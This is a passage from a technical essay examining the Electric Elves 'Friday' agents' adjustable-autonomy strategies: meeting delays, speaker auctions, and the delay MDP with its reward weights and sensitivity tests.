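| Twelve of 5 minutes | 18 | 84 |

If the penalty rises with each delay, even the short-sighted agent eventually stops, because the tenth five-minute delay would lose it 10.5 points, more than the 10 it is trying to save. By then it has already lost 49.5 points. To do better, it has to add up the penalties for the whole sequence before it starts. If it predicts that its user will be an hour late, it can then calculate that one long delay would lose only 7 points.

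A short delay can still be the right first step when it's uncertain how late the user will be. Suppose the user will arrive either five minutes or an hour late. Friday could postpone the meeting by five minutes and, if the user doesn't appear, by another 55. The penalty is 1.5 points for the first delay and 7.5 for the second, so this plan is better than a single hour-long delay if the chance that the user arrives only five minutes late is above about 27%. But it makes no sense to follow a failed five-minute delay with eleven more.

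### What a delay does to the wait cost

Scerri and colleagues call a D step a coordination change. At ISI, postponing or cancelling a meeting counted as a D. Other teams might use one to reorder their tasks or swap roles.

A D step has a value, v, which is the number of minutes it gains, and a cost, c, which is the team's immediate loss from making the change. After the step, the wait cost grows as if the time were v minutes earlier.

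Suppose Friday takes the step at time Δ and someone makes the decision at a later time t. The team has already lost W(Δ) by waiting. Between Δ and t it loses a further W(t − v) − W(Δ − v). The decision is therefore worth

Q(t) − W(Δ) − [W(t − v) − W(Δ − v)] − c

Scerri and colleagues give this expression twice, with conflicting signs. The version above matches their equation for the complete strategy and their verbal description. The version in their running text reverses the signs of the two terms in square brackets, which would make a decision more valuable the longer people had waited for it.

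The complete strategy is HDHA: Friday asks the user, postpones the meeting, goes on waiting for the user's answer, and finally decides alone at time T. Its expected utility has one part for each stage:

- a reply before the delay: ∫[0 to Δ] P(t) × (Q_H(t) − W(t)) dt
- a reply after the delay: ∫[Δ to T] P(t) × (Q_H(t) − W(Δ) + W(Δ − v) − W(t − v) − c) dt
- no reply by T: (Q_A(T) − W(Δ) + W(Δ − v) − W(T − v) − c) × ∫[T to ∞] P(t) dt

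For example, suppose a three o'clock meeting has the gently rising wait cost used earlier, which totals 0.05t² points after t minutes. If the user doesn't reply until 3:20, the team loses 20 points by waiting.

Now suppose Friday waits until 3:10 and then moves the meeting to 3:15. The penalty for the first ten minutes is 5 points. Nobody is waiting between 3:10 and 3:15, and the five minutes from 3:15 until the reply add 1.25 points. The total is 6.25 instead of 20, so the delay was worthwhile if its own penalty was less than 13.75 points. This assumes that people who have already sat down can make some use of the time between 3:10 and 3:15. If they can't, the penalty for the delay has to include the lost time.

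### When a delay is worth its cost

Scerri and colleagues state the condition for a worthwhile delay as Lemma 2. Adding a D step to a strategy improves it if

∫ P(t) × W(t) dt − ∫ P(t) × W(t | D) dt > c

where W(t | D) is the wait cost with the step included. In other words, the expected saving in wait costs has to exceed the cost of the delay.

The benefit depends on how quickly the user replies. Suppose a meeting is due to start and Friday asks its user what to do. The user's decision is worth 10 and Friday's is worth 1. Let V be the value of asking without postponing the meeting, if Friday takes back control at the best moment. Friday can also postpone the meeting by 15 minutes as soon as it asks.

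Let p be the chance that the user replies within those 15 minutes. If a reply comes, the team gets a decision worth 10 and nobody has waited. If none comes, Friday is back where it started, with a meeting about to begin and an unanswered question. Assuming that the chance of a reply in the next minute never changes, its position is still worth V. Before subtracting the cost of the delay, the gain is

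p × 10 + (1 − p) × V − V = p × (10 − V)

The first factor is small for people who reply slowly, and the second is small for people who reply quickly. The results below use the same wait cost as before.

| Average reply time | Chance of a reply within 15 minutes | Value without a delay | Gain from the delay, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | almost 100% | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 5 minutes | 95% | 7.6 | 2.3 |
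| 15 minutes | 63% | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| 1 hour | 22% | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 5 hours | 5% | 1.0 | 0.4 |

If the delay loses 3 points, it is worthwhile only for the user who takes 15 minutes on average to reply. Scerri and colleagues found the same pattern using a wait cost that grows exponentially. A user who replies quickly would have answered soon anyway, and one who hardly ever replies won't do so just because the meeting has moved. They add that a D step is useful in fewer situations if the wait cost grows more slowly.

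The disruption a delay causes matters just as much. Scerri and colleagues estimate that it varied about tenfold at ISI, from an informal meeting with colleagues to a full lecture room at five o'clock on a Friday. For the speaker auctions, they judged rescheduling the research meeting too disruptive, compared with cancelling it, to be a useful option, so the auctioneer's model had no D step.

Their own figures for meetings at ISI show that the D step rarely helped. They compared HA with HDA for small and large meetings, with the user in the office, away from the department or already at the meeting place. Adding the delay improved the result in only one of the six cases, a small meeting with the user in the office, where the value rose from 41.9 to 42.05. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, it cut the value from 14.6 to 7.7. This fits Lemma 2, since a user away from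 the department was unlikely to reply and moving a large meeting carried a high penalty.

These calculations assume that users stay where they are. A real user might be walking towards the building, so a delay would give them time to arrive as well as to answer.

### How many delays are enough

If one delay is worthwhile, a second might be too. Scerri and colleagues show in Lemma 3 that no fixed number of D steps is always best, because for any number, some combination of wait costs, reply times and decision quality makes a strategy with exactly that many the best one.

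For the user who takes 15 minutes on average to reply, Friday is in the same position after each unanswered 15-minute delay as it was before, so the gain from another delay is again 4.7. If every delay deducts 1 point and Friday can only postpone by 15 minutes at a time, it should keep postponing until the user replies, however long that takes. An agent that calculated perfectly could therefore make fifty delays if its designers had given the fiftieth the same penalty as the first.

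If the penalties for successive delays are 1, 2, 3 points and so on, Friday should stop after four delays, because the fifth penalty is more than 4.7. If they are 2, 4, 6 and so on, it should stop after two. A designer can make any number of delays optimal by changing how steeply the penalty rises.

Other factors can limit the number of delays. A delay slows the growth of the wait cost, so a second one may save less. Once the deadline has passed, a delay saves nothing. And because silence suggests that the user is away from their desk, the next delay is less likely to produce a reply than the example assumes.

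### A limit of three

The rebuilt Friday uses a Markov decision process (MDP) that subtracts a penalty, which rises with the number of times the meeting has moved. For up to three delays, the penalty also depends on the number of people attending, the length of the delay and the time left before the original start. From the fourth delay onwards, it is infinite, so no benefit can outweigh it.

The MDP also compares sequences of actions, whereas the early Friday chose one action at a time. Scerri and colleagues say the new agent avoids the old error because one large delay has a higher expected utility than a string of small ones, such as DDDD. But the infinite penalty rules out four delays anyway, so we can't conclude that the planning worked just because the agent never repeated the fifty delays.

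The MDP's policies did not always use a single delay either. For the small meeting with the user in the office, the policy was DDHDA, which uses all three permitted delays, two of them before Friday asks the user. In three of the other five cases it was DDHA. Scerri and colleagues explain the early delays as a way to gain time and reduce uncertainty. That may be a good reason, but the other participants would still have received two changes of time before Friday asked the person causing them.

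Lemma 3 implies that a fourth delay would be best for some meetings, but the fixed limit rules it out. This probably does little harm. In the example where successive delays carry penalties of 1, 2, 3 points and so on, a fourth delay would be worth about 0.7 points after its penalty. Friday would need it only if three 15-minute delays had passed without a reply, which happens about 5% of the time. The limit therefore lowers the value of the strategy by about 0.03 points out of 10. It also protects everyone if the designers guessed the penalties wrong.

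Scerri and colleagues also varied the costs to see how the policy would change. When they raised the cost of keeping people waiting in the meeting room, the MDP's policy called for postponing in more situations, but only where the meeting had already moved twice. A third delay was normally not worthwhile, but a high enough wait cost made it so. Without the infinite penalty, a still higher wait cost might have justified a fourth.

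Raising the penalty for the delays themselves had the opposite effect. Friday postponed meetings less often and more often announced that its user would not attend. The group avoided another change of time, but the late user had less chance to get there.

### Tests on random teams

Scerri and colleagues then checked whether longer strategies were useful outside their own office. They generated random sets of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, each with a random reply speed and a random but constant decision quality. The cost and value of a D step were also random. One agent in each set could always decide instantly, but its decisions were worse than anyone else's. The wait cost rose exponentially, at a rate that varied from set to set. For each set, they found the strategy with the highest expected utility.

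In 70% of cases, the best strategy included more than one transfer of control. The length depended on how fast the wait cost grew:

- When it grew very slowly, most of the best strategies had a single step. The agent handed the decision to whoever would make it best and waited.
- When it grew fast, most had two. The agent gave the best decision-maker a brief chance to reply, then took back control and decided.
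- In between, the lengths varied much more, and strategies often included several transfers of control and several D steps.

Even with up to 25 decision-makers to choose from, the best strategy usually had fewer than eight steps.

The 70% figure supports taking back control more than it supports postponing. A strategy such as H(5)A already has two transfers of control, so the early Friday's time-out would count towards the 70%. The percentage also depends on the researchers' range of wait costs, because a range with more slow-growing costs would have produced more one-step strategies. The variation with wait cost is more informative, since it shows that D steps are most useful when the team can wait a while but not indefinitely.

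## A researcher volunteered for a talk against his will

The early Friday also offered Milind Tambe as the speaker at a research meeting when he did not want to speak. Friday asked him, got no answer before the time-out, and then followed a rule that C4.5 had over-generalised from a few examples. Chalupsky and colleagues describe the incident without naming the user, whom Scerri and colleagues identify as Tambe. He co-authored both articles.

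A bad rule and an unanswered question, the causes of the two wrong cancellations, together produced this error. If Tambe had replied promptly, the bad rule would have done no harm.

Neither article reports whether he gave the talk. He could probably have withdrawn, because users could watch the bidding on screen and intervene. USC Viterbi's *The Hardest Working Elves in Cyberspace* (2001) also describes the research group as Tambe's own, so he was presumably the human leader who could overrule the result. A student might have found it harder to withdraw once an agent had promised the whole group a talk.

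### Two days to answer

Scerri and colleagues estimate that users took about two days on average to decide whether they wanted to present at a research meeting. If reply times follow the exponential distribution they assume for meetings, users would answer fewer than 0.2% of requests within five minutes, about 2% within an hour, and only 39% within a day. A time-out short enough for a late arrival would therefore almost always expire before the user answered Friday.

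The time-out also served no purpose here, because the talk was still days away and nobody was waiting in a meeting room. Friday could have left its question open while the group was still looking for a speaker. If Tambe had never replied, Friday could have made no offer, and the group would have had one fewer candidate.

Scerri and colleagues suggest postponing the meeting to give the user more time to respond, the same remedy they suggest for the cancelled research meeting. It suits the cancelled meeting better. Here, it would disrupt a whole group's schedule to get one person's answer about a talk, when Friday could have gained that time with almost no disruption.

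The group then built an MDP for volunteering a user, alongside those for rescheduling meetings and choosing the speaker. Scerri and colleagues report that the error never recurred. They consider the volunteering decision simpler than the others and do not describe its model, so this part of the redesign is harder to judge than the part that handles late arrivals.

### How the auction worked

Friday's offer of a speaker was a bid in an auction, which ran as follows:

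1. The system receives notice of a meeting that needs a presentation and opens an auction for the speaker's role.
2. It asks about each participant's capability and willingness to give the talk.
3. Each Friday can send its two-digit bid, which is 1,1 for a user who is both capable and willing. The digit for willingness reflects the user's answer or, if Friday acts alone, Friday's own estimate.
4. As the bids arrive, the auctioneer agent decides whether to keep waiting, choose a speaker itself, or transfer the choice to the group's human leader.
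5. Once the agent or the leader has chosen, the system tells everyone who will attend.

The capability digit depended on the records in the matchmaker, Phosphorus. For example, its entry for people who could discuss the Phosphorus project listed four names. A zero meant that Phosphorus had found no match for the person, who might still have been able to give a good talk.

The auctioneer's confidence in its choice depended on how many bids it had, how good the best one was, and how far that bid was ahead of the next. If everyone had bid and one person stood out, it could safely choose alone. A mistaken bid like the one for Tambe therefore put forward an unwilling speaker and could also make the auctioneer more confident about choosing him.

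### What waiting costs the speaker

Each day the auction stays open leaves the speaker one less day to prepare. The table shows the trade-off for an auction that opens four days before the meeting, assuming that nine users take two days on average to reply and that their Fridays bid only after hearing from them.

| Days the auction stays open | Expected bids, out of nine | Days left to prepare |
|---|---|---|
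| 1 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 2 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 1 |
| 4 | 7.8 | 0 |

Waiting a second day brings in about two more bids, and waiting a fourth brings in less than one. But waiting the fourth day also leaves the speaker no time. At some point the auctioneer should stop waiting, even if some users have not replied.

The two-digit bid further weakens the case for waiting. It has only four possible values, so once somebody has bid 1,1, no later bid can beat it. If the auctioneer keeps waiting after that, the main benefit is a choice between equally good candidates.

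### How sensible bids can produce the same speaker every week

That choice matters because the group may not want to hear from the same person every week. *Adjustable autonomy in real-world multi-agent environments* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2001) describes this kind of problem as one of the new difficulties of agent teams. Each agent can make an appropriate decision for its own user while the team still gets a bad result.

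Two researchers might both be able and willing to give the talk every week, but one replies to Friday in half a day on average and the other takes the usual two days. If the auctioneer closed the auction at the first 1,1 bid, the quicker researcher would give the talk about 80% of the time. This would happen without either Friday making a mistake, because the bids don't include who spoke last week and an early close favours people who answer quickly.

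Waiting for both bids removes the advantage of bidding quickly, but the auctioneer still needs a way to choose between them. The human leader can see that one person has been speaking too often, and may also want a particular person for a meeting, information that no individual Friday would have.

USC Viterbi's article describes a more automatic solution, in which the agents signed people up based on who was ready, "or should be ready", and who had gone longest without presenting. The two-digit bid could not include the date of a person's last talk, so the auctioneer may have used that date to break ties. Neither of the two technical articles mentions such a rule.

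### Eight auctions

Chalupsky and colleagues list eight auctions. Their table gives no year, but the evidence discussed below points to 2000.

| Meeting | Bids | Winner | Winning bid (capable, willing) | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July | 7 | Scerri | 1,1 | Human |
| 20 July | 9 | Scerri | 1,1 | Agent |
| 27 July | 7 | Kulkarni | 0,1 | Agent |
| 3 August | 8 | Nair | 1,1 | Agent |
| 31 August | 4 | Tambe | 1,1 | Agent |
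| 19 September | 6 | A visitor | None | Human |
| 31 October | 7 | Tambe | 1,1 | Agent |
| 21 November | 7 | Nair | 1,1 | Agent |

The auctions were meant to be weekly, but the group canceled several meetings that summer because of conference travel and holidays. Assuming all nine users could bid each time, the auctioneer received 55 of 72 possible bids, or 76%. It received bids from everyone only once, so an auctioneer that required a complete set would nearly always have run out of time.

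On 27 July, the winner was willing but not listed as capable. Seven people's Fridays had bid, and presumably none of the others had offered 1,1, the best possible bid, which meant both capable and willing. Chalupsky and colleagues see this as evidence of flexibility, because the team found a speaker without such a bid. Preferring willingness to capability was also sensible. Someone who wants to speak can prepare a talk on a subject that Phosphorus has not connected with them, whereas a capable person who does not want to speak would be volunteered against their will, as Tambe was by his Friday.

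The auction for 31 August closed with only four bids. The other five users' Fridays had not bid when the system announced the winner. Tambe's bid was 1,1, so the missing bids could at most have tied with it. A tie might have given somebody else a turn, but the group had a capable speaker who was, according to his bid, willing.

That bid was probably not the one he had objected to, because the early version of Friday made the mistake, and the group's logs show that an MDP was already choosing when to close auctions on 20 July. But neither article dates the unwanted bid, and the group may not have replaced the rules for volunteering users at the same time.

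Humans chose the speaker twice. Both articles attribute this to exceptional circumstances and give a visitor as an example. That fits 19 September, when a visitor spoke without bidding. Neither article explains the decision of 6 July, when the leader chose Scerri. Scerri's bid was 1,1, so the auctioneer could have made the same choice.

Four members of the group gave seven of the eight talks in these records, and a visitor gave the other. Scerri won the first two auctions listed, the second by the agent's decision, but his colleagues may not have been willing to speak that week. Without the losing bids, we can't tell whether the auctioneer shared out the talks well.

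The auctioneer agent made the choice in six of the eight cases, but it may have asked the leader first in some of them. If the leader doesn't reply, the agent can decide alone. The tables would list that as an automatic decision, the same as one in which the agent never asked.

### Two versions of the record

Scerri and colleagues also publish a table of the auctions, but theirs has seven entries, five of them automatic. They date all seven to 2001 and list 3 August twice, once with eight bids and once with four.

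The shorter table omits the automatic decision of 21 November, which accounts for the difference in both totals. The group may have compiled that table before the meeting and reused it, although neither article explains the omission.

The second "3 August" is almost certainly 31 August with its last digit missing. The number of bids, the winner and the winning bid all match the longer table's entry for 31 August. That date fell on a Thursday in 2000, like the other four summer meetings.

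The year 2001 is probably a mistake too. Elsewhere in the same article, Scerri and colleagues date the auctions of 20 July, 27 July and 3 August to 2000, with the same numbers of bids. They also say that these auctions had already appeared in their 2001 conference paper, and that the system was used heavily from June to December 2000. These mistakes don't change what happened in any auction, but anyone who combined the two tables without checking could count fifteen auctions instead of eight.

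### Three lines of code

The auctioneer's MDP worked out in advance what to do for each combination of time and bids. The group had chosen this method because it had worked for late arrivals, but they later realised that closing an auction was a more uniform problem. The research meeting was much the same each time, so the harm from a late decision hardly changed. Individual users might bid quickly one week and slowly the next, but these differences tended to cancel out across the group, so bids arrived in a fairly regular pattern.

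In such steady conditions one strategy can serve every time, and Scerri and colleagues calculated that the best one was HA. Here the human leader has the first chance to choose the speaker, and the auctioneer chooses if the leader has not done so in time. They replaced the general MDP code with three lines that carried out this strategy, using the number of bids as an estimate of how good the agent's own choice would be. (The caption to their results attaches this estimate to the other decision-maker, apparently by mistake.)

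They checked the replacement by running it on the log files from three real auctions and comparing when the two programs would have closed each one. The figures show the percentage of the total auction time remaining at closing. For example, if an auction opens four days before the meeting and closes one day before it, 25% of the time remains.

| Meeting | Bids | Time remaining when the MDP closed | Time remaining when HA closed |
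|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July 2000 | 9 | 25% | 26% |
| 27 July 2000 | 7 | 14% | 20% |
| 3 August 2000 | 8 | 29% | 23% |

Scerri and colleagues conclude that the two programs produced the same result, with closing times only a few hours apart. In a four-day auction, six percentage points is just under six hours, which would rarely matter to someone preparing a talk.

They attribute the remaining differences to the MDP's greater sensitivity to incoming bids. The figures fit this explanation. HA's closing times follow the number of bids exactly, with three percentage points more time remaining for each extra bid. The MDP also factored in the quality of the bids, and it waited longest on 27 July, the only one of the three occasions when the best bid was not 1,1. Waiting a few more hours for a better candidate was reasonable there. The three-line version would have closed earlier because it only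 counted the bids.

Three auctions are too few to show that the programs were generally equivalent. All three meetings took place within two weeks, attracted at least seven bids and ended in an automatic decision. The auction that closed on four bids would have been a harder test. If each missing bid had continued to delay HA by three percentage points of the available time, it would have waited until only about 11% remained. Scerri and colleagues do not report what either program did with that auction.

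An even simpler rule, always closing the auction with 23% of the time remaining (the MDP's average for these three auctions), would also have come close to the MDP. It would have differed by 2, 9 and 6 percentage points, compared with 1, 6 and 6 for HA. The rule relies on hindsight, but the comparison shows that three cases are weak evidence of the strategy's quality. They do support the narrower claim that timing these auctions did not require an MDP.

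## How the rebuilt agent decided when to ask

Late arrivals varied more than speaker auctions. The best strategy depended on the meeting and the user's location, so the group kept a full MDP for this decision. An MDP describes the situations an agent can be in (its states), the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to a particular next state, and the reward or penalty for each step. A standard algorithm then computes a policy, a table giving the best action for every state.

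Scerri and colleagues call their model the delay MDP. Friday could apply it to any meeting it monitored. Once Friday had the policy, it only had to look up the current state to choose an action.

### States, actions and probabilities

A state in the delay MDP combines several facts:

- who has control of the decision, the user or Friday
- the user's location, such as the office, the meeting place or somewhere outside the department
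- the meeting's original starting time
- the time relative to the current start, such as five minutes before it
- the status of the meeting
- the user's reply, if there is one

The state must also show how often the meeting has moved, because the penalty for a delay depends on that.

The general model distinguishes what the team originally expected, what it expects now and what the agent expects. For example, the team may have planned to meet at 3:00 and moved the meeting to 3:15 at the user's request, while the agent estimates that the user will arrive at 3:30. The delay MDP uses the user's location in place of the agent's estimate, since someone who is outside the department shortly before the meeting will probably be late or absent.

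Each meeting has about 2,800 states, mainly because the researchers divided time very finely. (In a separate experiment they count 2,760 states for the original delay MDP, without explaining the difference.)

Friday can ask the user, wait, postpone the meeting by a shorter or longer time, cancel it, or announce that the user will or will not attend. Each state allows only some of these actions, about 3.3 on average. Waiting can be the best action even before Friday has asked anything, because a later question may get a better answer.

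When Friday asks or waits, the clock moves forward one step. The reply curve, P(t), gives the chance that the user replies during that step. With one-minute steps, exponential reply times would give an 18% chance of a reply per step at a workstation and less than 2% on a Palm. (As in Lemma 1, the published formula leaves out the condition that no reply has come so far.) The model also has a probability for each change in the user's location, such as a move from the office to the meeting place. Chalupsky and colleagues report that the agents could learn some of the probabilities from experience, such as the chance that a user would arrive on time.

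In the model, postponing a meeting takes no time, but it changes the current time relative to the meeting's start. If the agent delays a 3:00 meeting by 15 minutes at 3:05, the state changes from five minutes after the start to ten minutes before it.

### What the model rewards

The reward for taking an action in a given state has five parts:

R = Q_H − λ₁f₁ − λ₂f₂ + λ₃f₃ − λ₄f₄

- Q_H is the value of the user's decision, which counts only if the user replies.
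- f₁ is the penalty for moving the meeting. It is infinite from the fourth delay onwards.
- f₂ is the penalty for lateness. It is zero if the user arrives by the scheduled time, and otherwise depends on how late they are and on the meeting.
- f₃ is the value of the meeting itself. If the meeting takes place without the user, it is worth r_α. If the user attends, their contribution r_user is added. If the meeting does not take place, f₃ is zero.
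- f₄ is the penalty for asking the user. A message to a mobile phone carries a higher penalty than a dialog box on a workstation.

Each λ is a weight that makes its part of the reward count for more or less. (The published equation adds the last part instead of subtracting it, which works only if the penalties for asking are negative numbers.)

The general model has two penalties in place of f₂, one for leaving the team without information and one for giving it a wrong idea of what the user will do. The group merged them into f₂ for meetings because both mistakes leave people waiting in a room.

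The value of the meeting, f₃, penalizes a wrong cancellation, since cancelling gives up both r_α and r_user. This protects a meeting like the one with the division director only if its value in the model is high, and Scerri and colleagues do not explain how Friday assigned values to particular meetings.

The MDP calculates the quality of Friday's own decision from what might happen after each announcement, since the formula has no separate entry for it. In an invented example, a three o'clock meeting is worth 4 points without the user and 10 with them. At 2:55 the user is still in the office. There is a 20% chance that they will arrive at 3:00, a 60% chance that they will arrive at 3:15, and a 20% chance that they will not come.

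If the others have to wait, they start without the user after 15 minutes, and the wait loses 3 points. Postponing the meeting by 15 minutes loses 1.5 points.

| What Friday announces | Expected value of the meeting | Expected penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user will attend at 3:00 | 8.8 | 2.4 | 6.4 |
| The meeting will start at 3:15 | 8.8 | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| The user will not attend | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
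| The meeting will not take place | 0 | 0 or more | 0 or less |

If Friday has to decide alone, it should postpone the meeting. If it knew which of the three cases applied, it could choose the best action for that case and average 7.9 points, which is 1.2 more than it would average by always postponing. Friday should therefore ask the user only if the interruption, the wait and the risk of getting no reply together lose less than 1.2 points.

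### From rewards to a policy

An agent can't compare every possible policy. With 2,760 states and an average of 3.3 actions in each, the number of policies could have more than 1,400 digits. The group used a standard method called value iteration, which calculates how good each state is from how good its possible successors are:

new V(s) = the highest value, over all actions a, of R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × old V(s′)

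Here V(s) is the value of state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The algorithm starts with a rough value for every state and repeats the calculation until the values settle. The policy then assigns each state the action that gave the highest value.

Chalupsky and colleagues describe one policy that this method produced. If the user has not arrived five minutes before the meeting, Friday asks what to do. If the user is still absent at the start, Friday waits. If the user is absent five minutes after the start, Friday postpones the meeting by 15 minutes without further permission. This strategy is written HD.

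A small invented example leads to the same three actions. Suppose a reply from the user is worth 10 points, and once Friday has asked, there is a 40% chance of getting one in any five minutes. Postponing the meeting is worth 5 points at any time, after subtracting its penalty. Interrupting the user to ask loses 1 point. Nobody is waiting before 3:00, the five minutes after 3:00 lose 1 point, and the five minutes after 3:05 lose 3 because people are getting impatient. Waiting beyond 3:10 loses even more.

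The calculation is easiest to follow from the latest time to the earliest.

| Time | Value of asking or of waiting for a reply | Value of postponing now | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:05 | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 − 3 = 4 | 5 | Postpone |
| 3:00 | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 − 1 = 6 | 5 | Wait |
| 2:55 | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 − 1 = 6.6 | 5 | Ask |

At 3:00, waiting is better because Friday can still postpone the meeting five minutes later if no reply comes. At 2:55, asking has a higher value because Friday will have two chances to get an answer before it has to act.

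The result changes if the user has only a Palm, because the chance of a reply within five minutes is then about 8%. Asking at 2:55 is worth about 4.4 points, less than postponing, so Friday should postpone the meeting without asking.

The rebuilt Friday can wait longer than the early version's five minutes, and it doesn't have to finish with a final decision. It checks the policy again whenever the state changes. For example, if the user walks into the meeting room at 3:02, that changes the state, and Friday can announce that the user is attending.

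The published policy still leaves the rest of the team waiting, because Friday tells them nothing until 3:05. In a meeting of six, the other five people lose five minutes each, or 25 person-minutes in total, before they learn of the delay. Waiting can still be the best choice under the MDP if a reply is likely enough.

### How closely the policies matched the utility model

Scerri and colleagues compared the strategies the MDP chose with those their utility model favoured for a small meeting in which the user was an active participant and a large one in which the user was passive. They considered only cases in which the user stayed in one place, because their model assumes this.

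| User's location | A | H | HA | HDA | Strategy from the MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small meeting** | | | | | |
| Office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 | DDHDA |
| Away from the department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 | DDHA |
| Meeting place | 14.8 | −2 × 10⁵ | 39.2 | 39.1 | HA |
| **Large meeting** | | | | | |
| Office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 | DDHA |
| Away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 | DDHA |
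| Meeting place | 14.5 | −7 × 10¹⁴ | 25.1 | 23.5 | HA |

The enormous losses under H come from the assumption that the wait cost grows exponentially. If the user takes five minutes on average to reply, the chance that Friday is still waiting halves about every three and a half minutes. If the wait cost doubles faster than that, each extra minute adds more to the expected loss than the one before, and the total depends mostly on the deadline the designers chose. The exact figures therefore mean little, but they show that Friday should not wait indefinitely.

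According to Scerri and colleagues, the MDP matches the model exactly, apart from a slight discrepancy in the first case, if one ignores any D (delay) steps at the start of a strategy. The published figures don't show this discrepancy. Without its opening delays, DDHDA becomes HDA, which also has the highest value in that row.

The model matches the MDP's strategy least well for the large meeting with the user away from the department. It gives A and HA the same value, 14.6, but leaves out the penalty for asking. Including even a small penalty would make A the better choice, yet the MDP's strategy has Friday ask.

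If the opening delays are removed, the two methods agree in five cases and arguably in the sixth. Otherwise, they agree only in the two cases where the user is at the meeting place.

The opening delays may still have been sensible, since they give a user who is on the move time to arrive. The utility model can't represent the benefit of this extra time, so it can't show whether two opening delays were a good idea. The researchers picked out the cases where the user had stayed in the same place, but Friday could not have known this when it postponed the meeting. The researchers also didn't calculate the value of DDHA or DDHDA, the strategies the MDP chose in four of the six cases.

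The remaining agreement is a weak test. Without the opening delays, the MDP's strategy is HA in five of the six cases, so a rule that always used HA would have done just as well. The same researchers also developed both the model and the MDP, using the same ideas about costs. The agreement suggests that they implemented the theory correctly, but not that the theory described real users.

The model also represents Friday's knowledge crudely, giving Friday's own decision almost the same value wherever the user is. Friday should find it much easier to predict whether a user will attend when that user is already at the meeting place. The MDP does use location to estimate how late the user will be.

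### Changing the weights

The researchers had to choose the weights in the reward formula, so they tested how other choices would change the policy. They varied one weight at a time, computed a new policy for each value, and counted the states in which the policy had Friday ask, postpone the meeting, or announce that the user would or would not attend. In another experiment, they varied the average reply time and the penalty for asking together.

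| What the researchers varied | Value in actual use | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for moving the meeting | 2 | Requests to the user first rise, then fall |
| Penalty for making people wait | 1 | Requests to the user first rise, then fall |
| Value of the meeting without the user | 0.25 | Large changes in parts of the range |
| Average reply time and penalty for asking | Varies with location and device | Fewer requests if replies are slow or asking is expensive |

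Each of the values in use multiplies a different function, so they don't mean that moving a meeting was twice as bad as making people wait. Their relative sizes still affect the policy, but doubling every part of the reward would not change it.

#### Why requests peak in the middle

Friday asked most often when the penalty for moving a meeting was moderate, even though a mistaken delay does more harm as the penalty rises. Scerri and colleagues describe this pattern as previously unreported.

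The user's answer helps only if it might change what Friday does. As an invented example, suppose a late user is equally likely to arrive within 15 minutes or not come at all, and having them at the meeting is worth 10 points. Friday can postpone the meeting by 15 minutes or announce that the user will not attend. If it asks, it gets a correct answer immediately.

| Penalty for the delay | Postpone without asking | Announce absence without asking | Ask, then do what fits the answer | Gain from asking |
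|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a delay does no harm, Friday can postpone the meeting whether or not the user is coming. If a delay loses 10 points, it isn't worth making even for a user who is certain to arrive. In both cases Friday can act without asking. At a penalty of 5, postponing and announcing an absence look equally good, and the user's answer would show which is right. If interrupting the user loses 2 points, Friday should ask only when the penalty for the delay is between 4 and 6.

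The penalty for making people wait produced a similar peak for a different reason. A higher penalty makes Friday's mistakes more harmful, but it also makes waiting for a reply more harmful.

Suppose there is an even chance that the user will be 15 minutes late. If Friday announces that they will attend on time, the group loses seven and a half minutes on average. If it announces that they will not attend, the expected loss is 5 points, because the user might have been on time. Asking takes three minutes of waiting and loses 1 point for the interruption, but Friday then makes the right decision.

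If each minute loses 0.1 points, announcing that the user will attend loses 0.75, compared with 1.3 for asking. At 0.5 points per minute, asking is best because it loses 2.5, compared with 3.75 for announcing attendance and 5 for announcing an absence. At 2 points per minute, asking loses 7, so Friday should announce an absence and let the others start. Friday acts alone at the lowest rate because a mistake would do little harm, and at the highest because waiting for an answer would do too much.

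#### Where small changes made a difference

The policy shifted much more abruptly when the researchers changed how much the meeting was worth without the user, a value that affects several things at once. If a meeting is nearly worthless without the user, for example, announcing that the user will attend becomes much more attractive, and the expected quality of Friday's decisions also changes.

For a given penalty for asking, the number of requests also showed a threshold as replies became slower. It stayed fairly level, then dropped quickly and levelled off again. Scerri and colleagues explain that the user's decision was often better than Friday's by a similar amount in different states, so as the expected wait grew, it outweighed that advantage in many states at nearly the same point. If the penalty for asking was low enough, Friday sometimes asked even when it expected a slow reply, but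 it stopped asking altogether when replies were very slow.

ISI's values for the three weights were all in ranges where small changes had little effect on the agent's policy. This mattered because nobody could have known whether the right penalty for moving a meeting was 2 or 2.1. Scerri and colleagues conclude that small errors in the model should not affect users much, but warn that another application's values might fall in a range where small changes alter the policy sharply.

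The researchers counted how many states called for a request, but that number can stay the same even if different states call for one. They also counted a state that Friday entered every day the same as one it never reached. Because they varied the three weights separately, the experiments don't show what would happen if several were wrong at once.

### What the model takes for granted

Scerri and colleagues call the resulting policy optimal, given the probabilities and rewards in the model. The algorithm finds the best policy for a given set of penalties but doesn't check whether the penalties are right. The group set these by hand, so they had to decide how many minutes of other people's time it was worth to have one more person at a meeting. Users might well have disagreed about that.

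Users knew their own habits better than the designers did, but as Scerri and colleagues point out, a typical user can't express that knowledge as transition probabilities and a reward function. Friday might have needed a very large number of interactions to learn it from experience, and would have had to work without it in the meantime. The group instead let users forbid or require particular actions.

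Another assumption is that the user's location, which is part of the state, is correct. If the sensors get it wrong, Friday looks up the wrong state and may follow a policy meant for a user who will reply in five minutes when its own user will take an hour.

A long silence from the user should lower Friday's confidence in the user's reported location, but the delay MDP cannot make this inference. As long as the sensors place the user in the office, the MDP keeps using the reply times for someone in the office.

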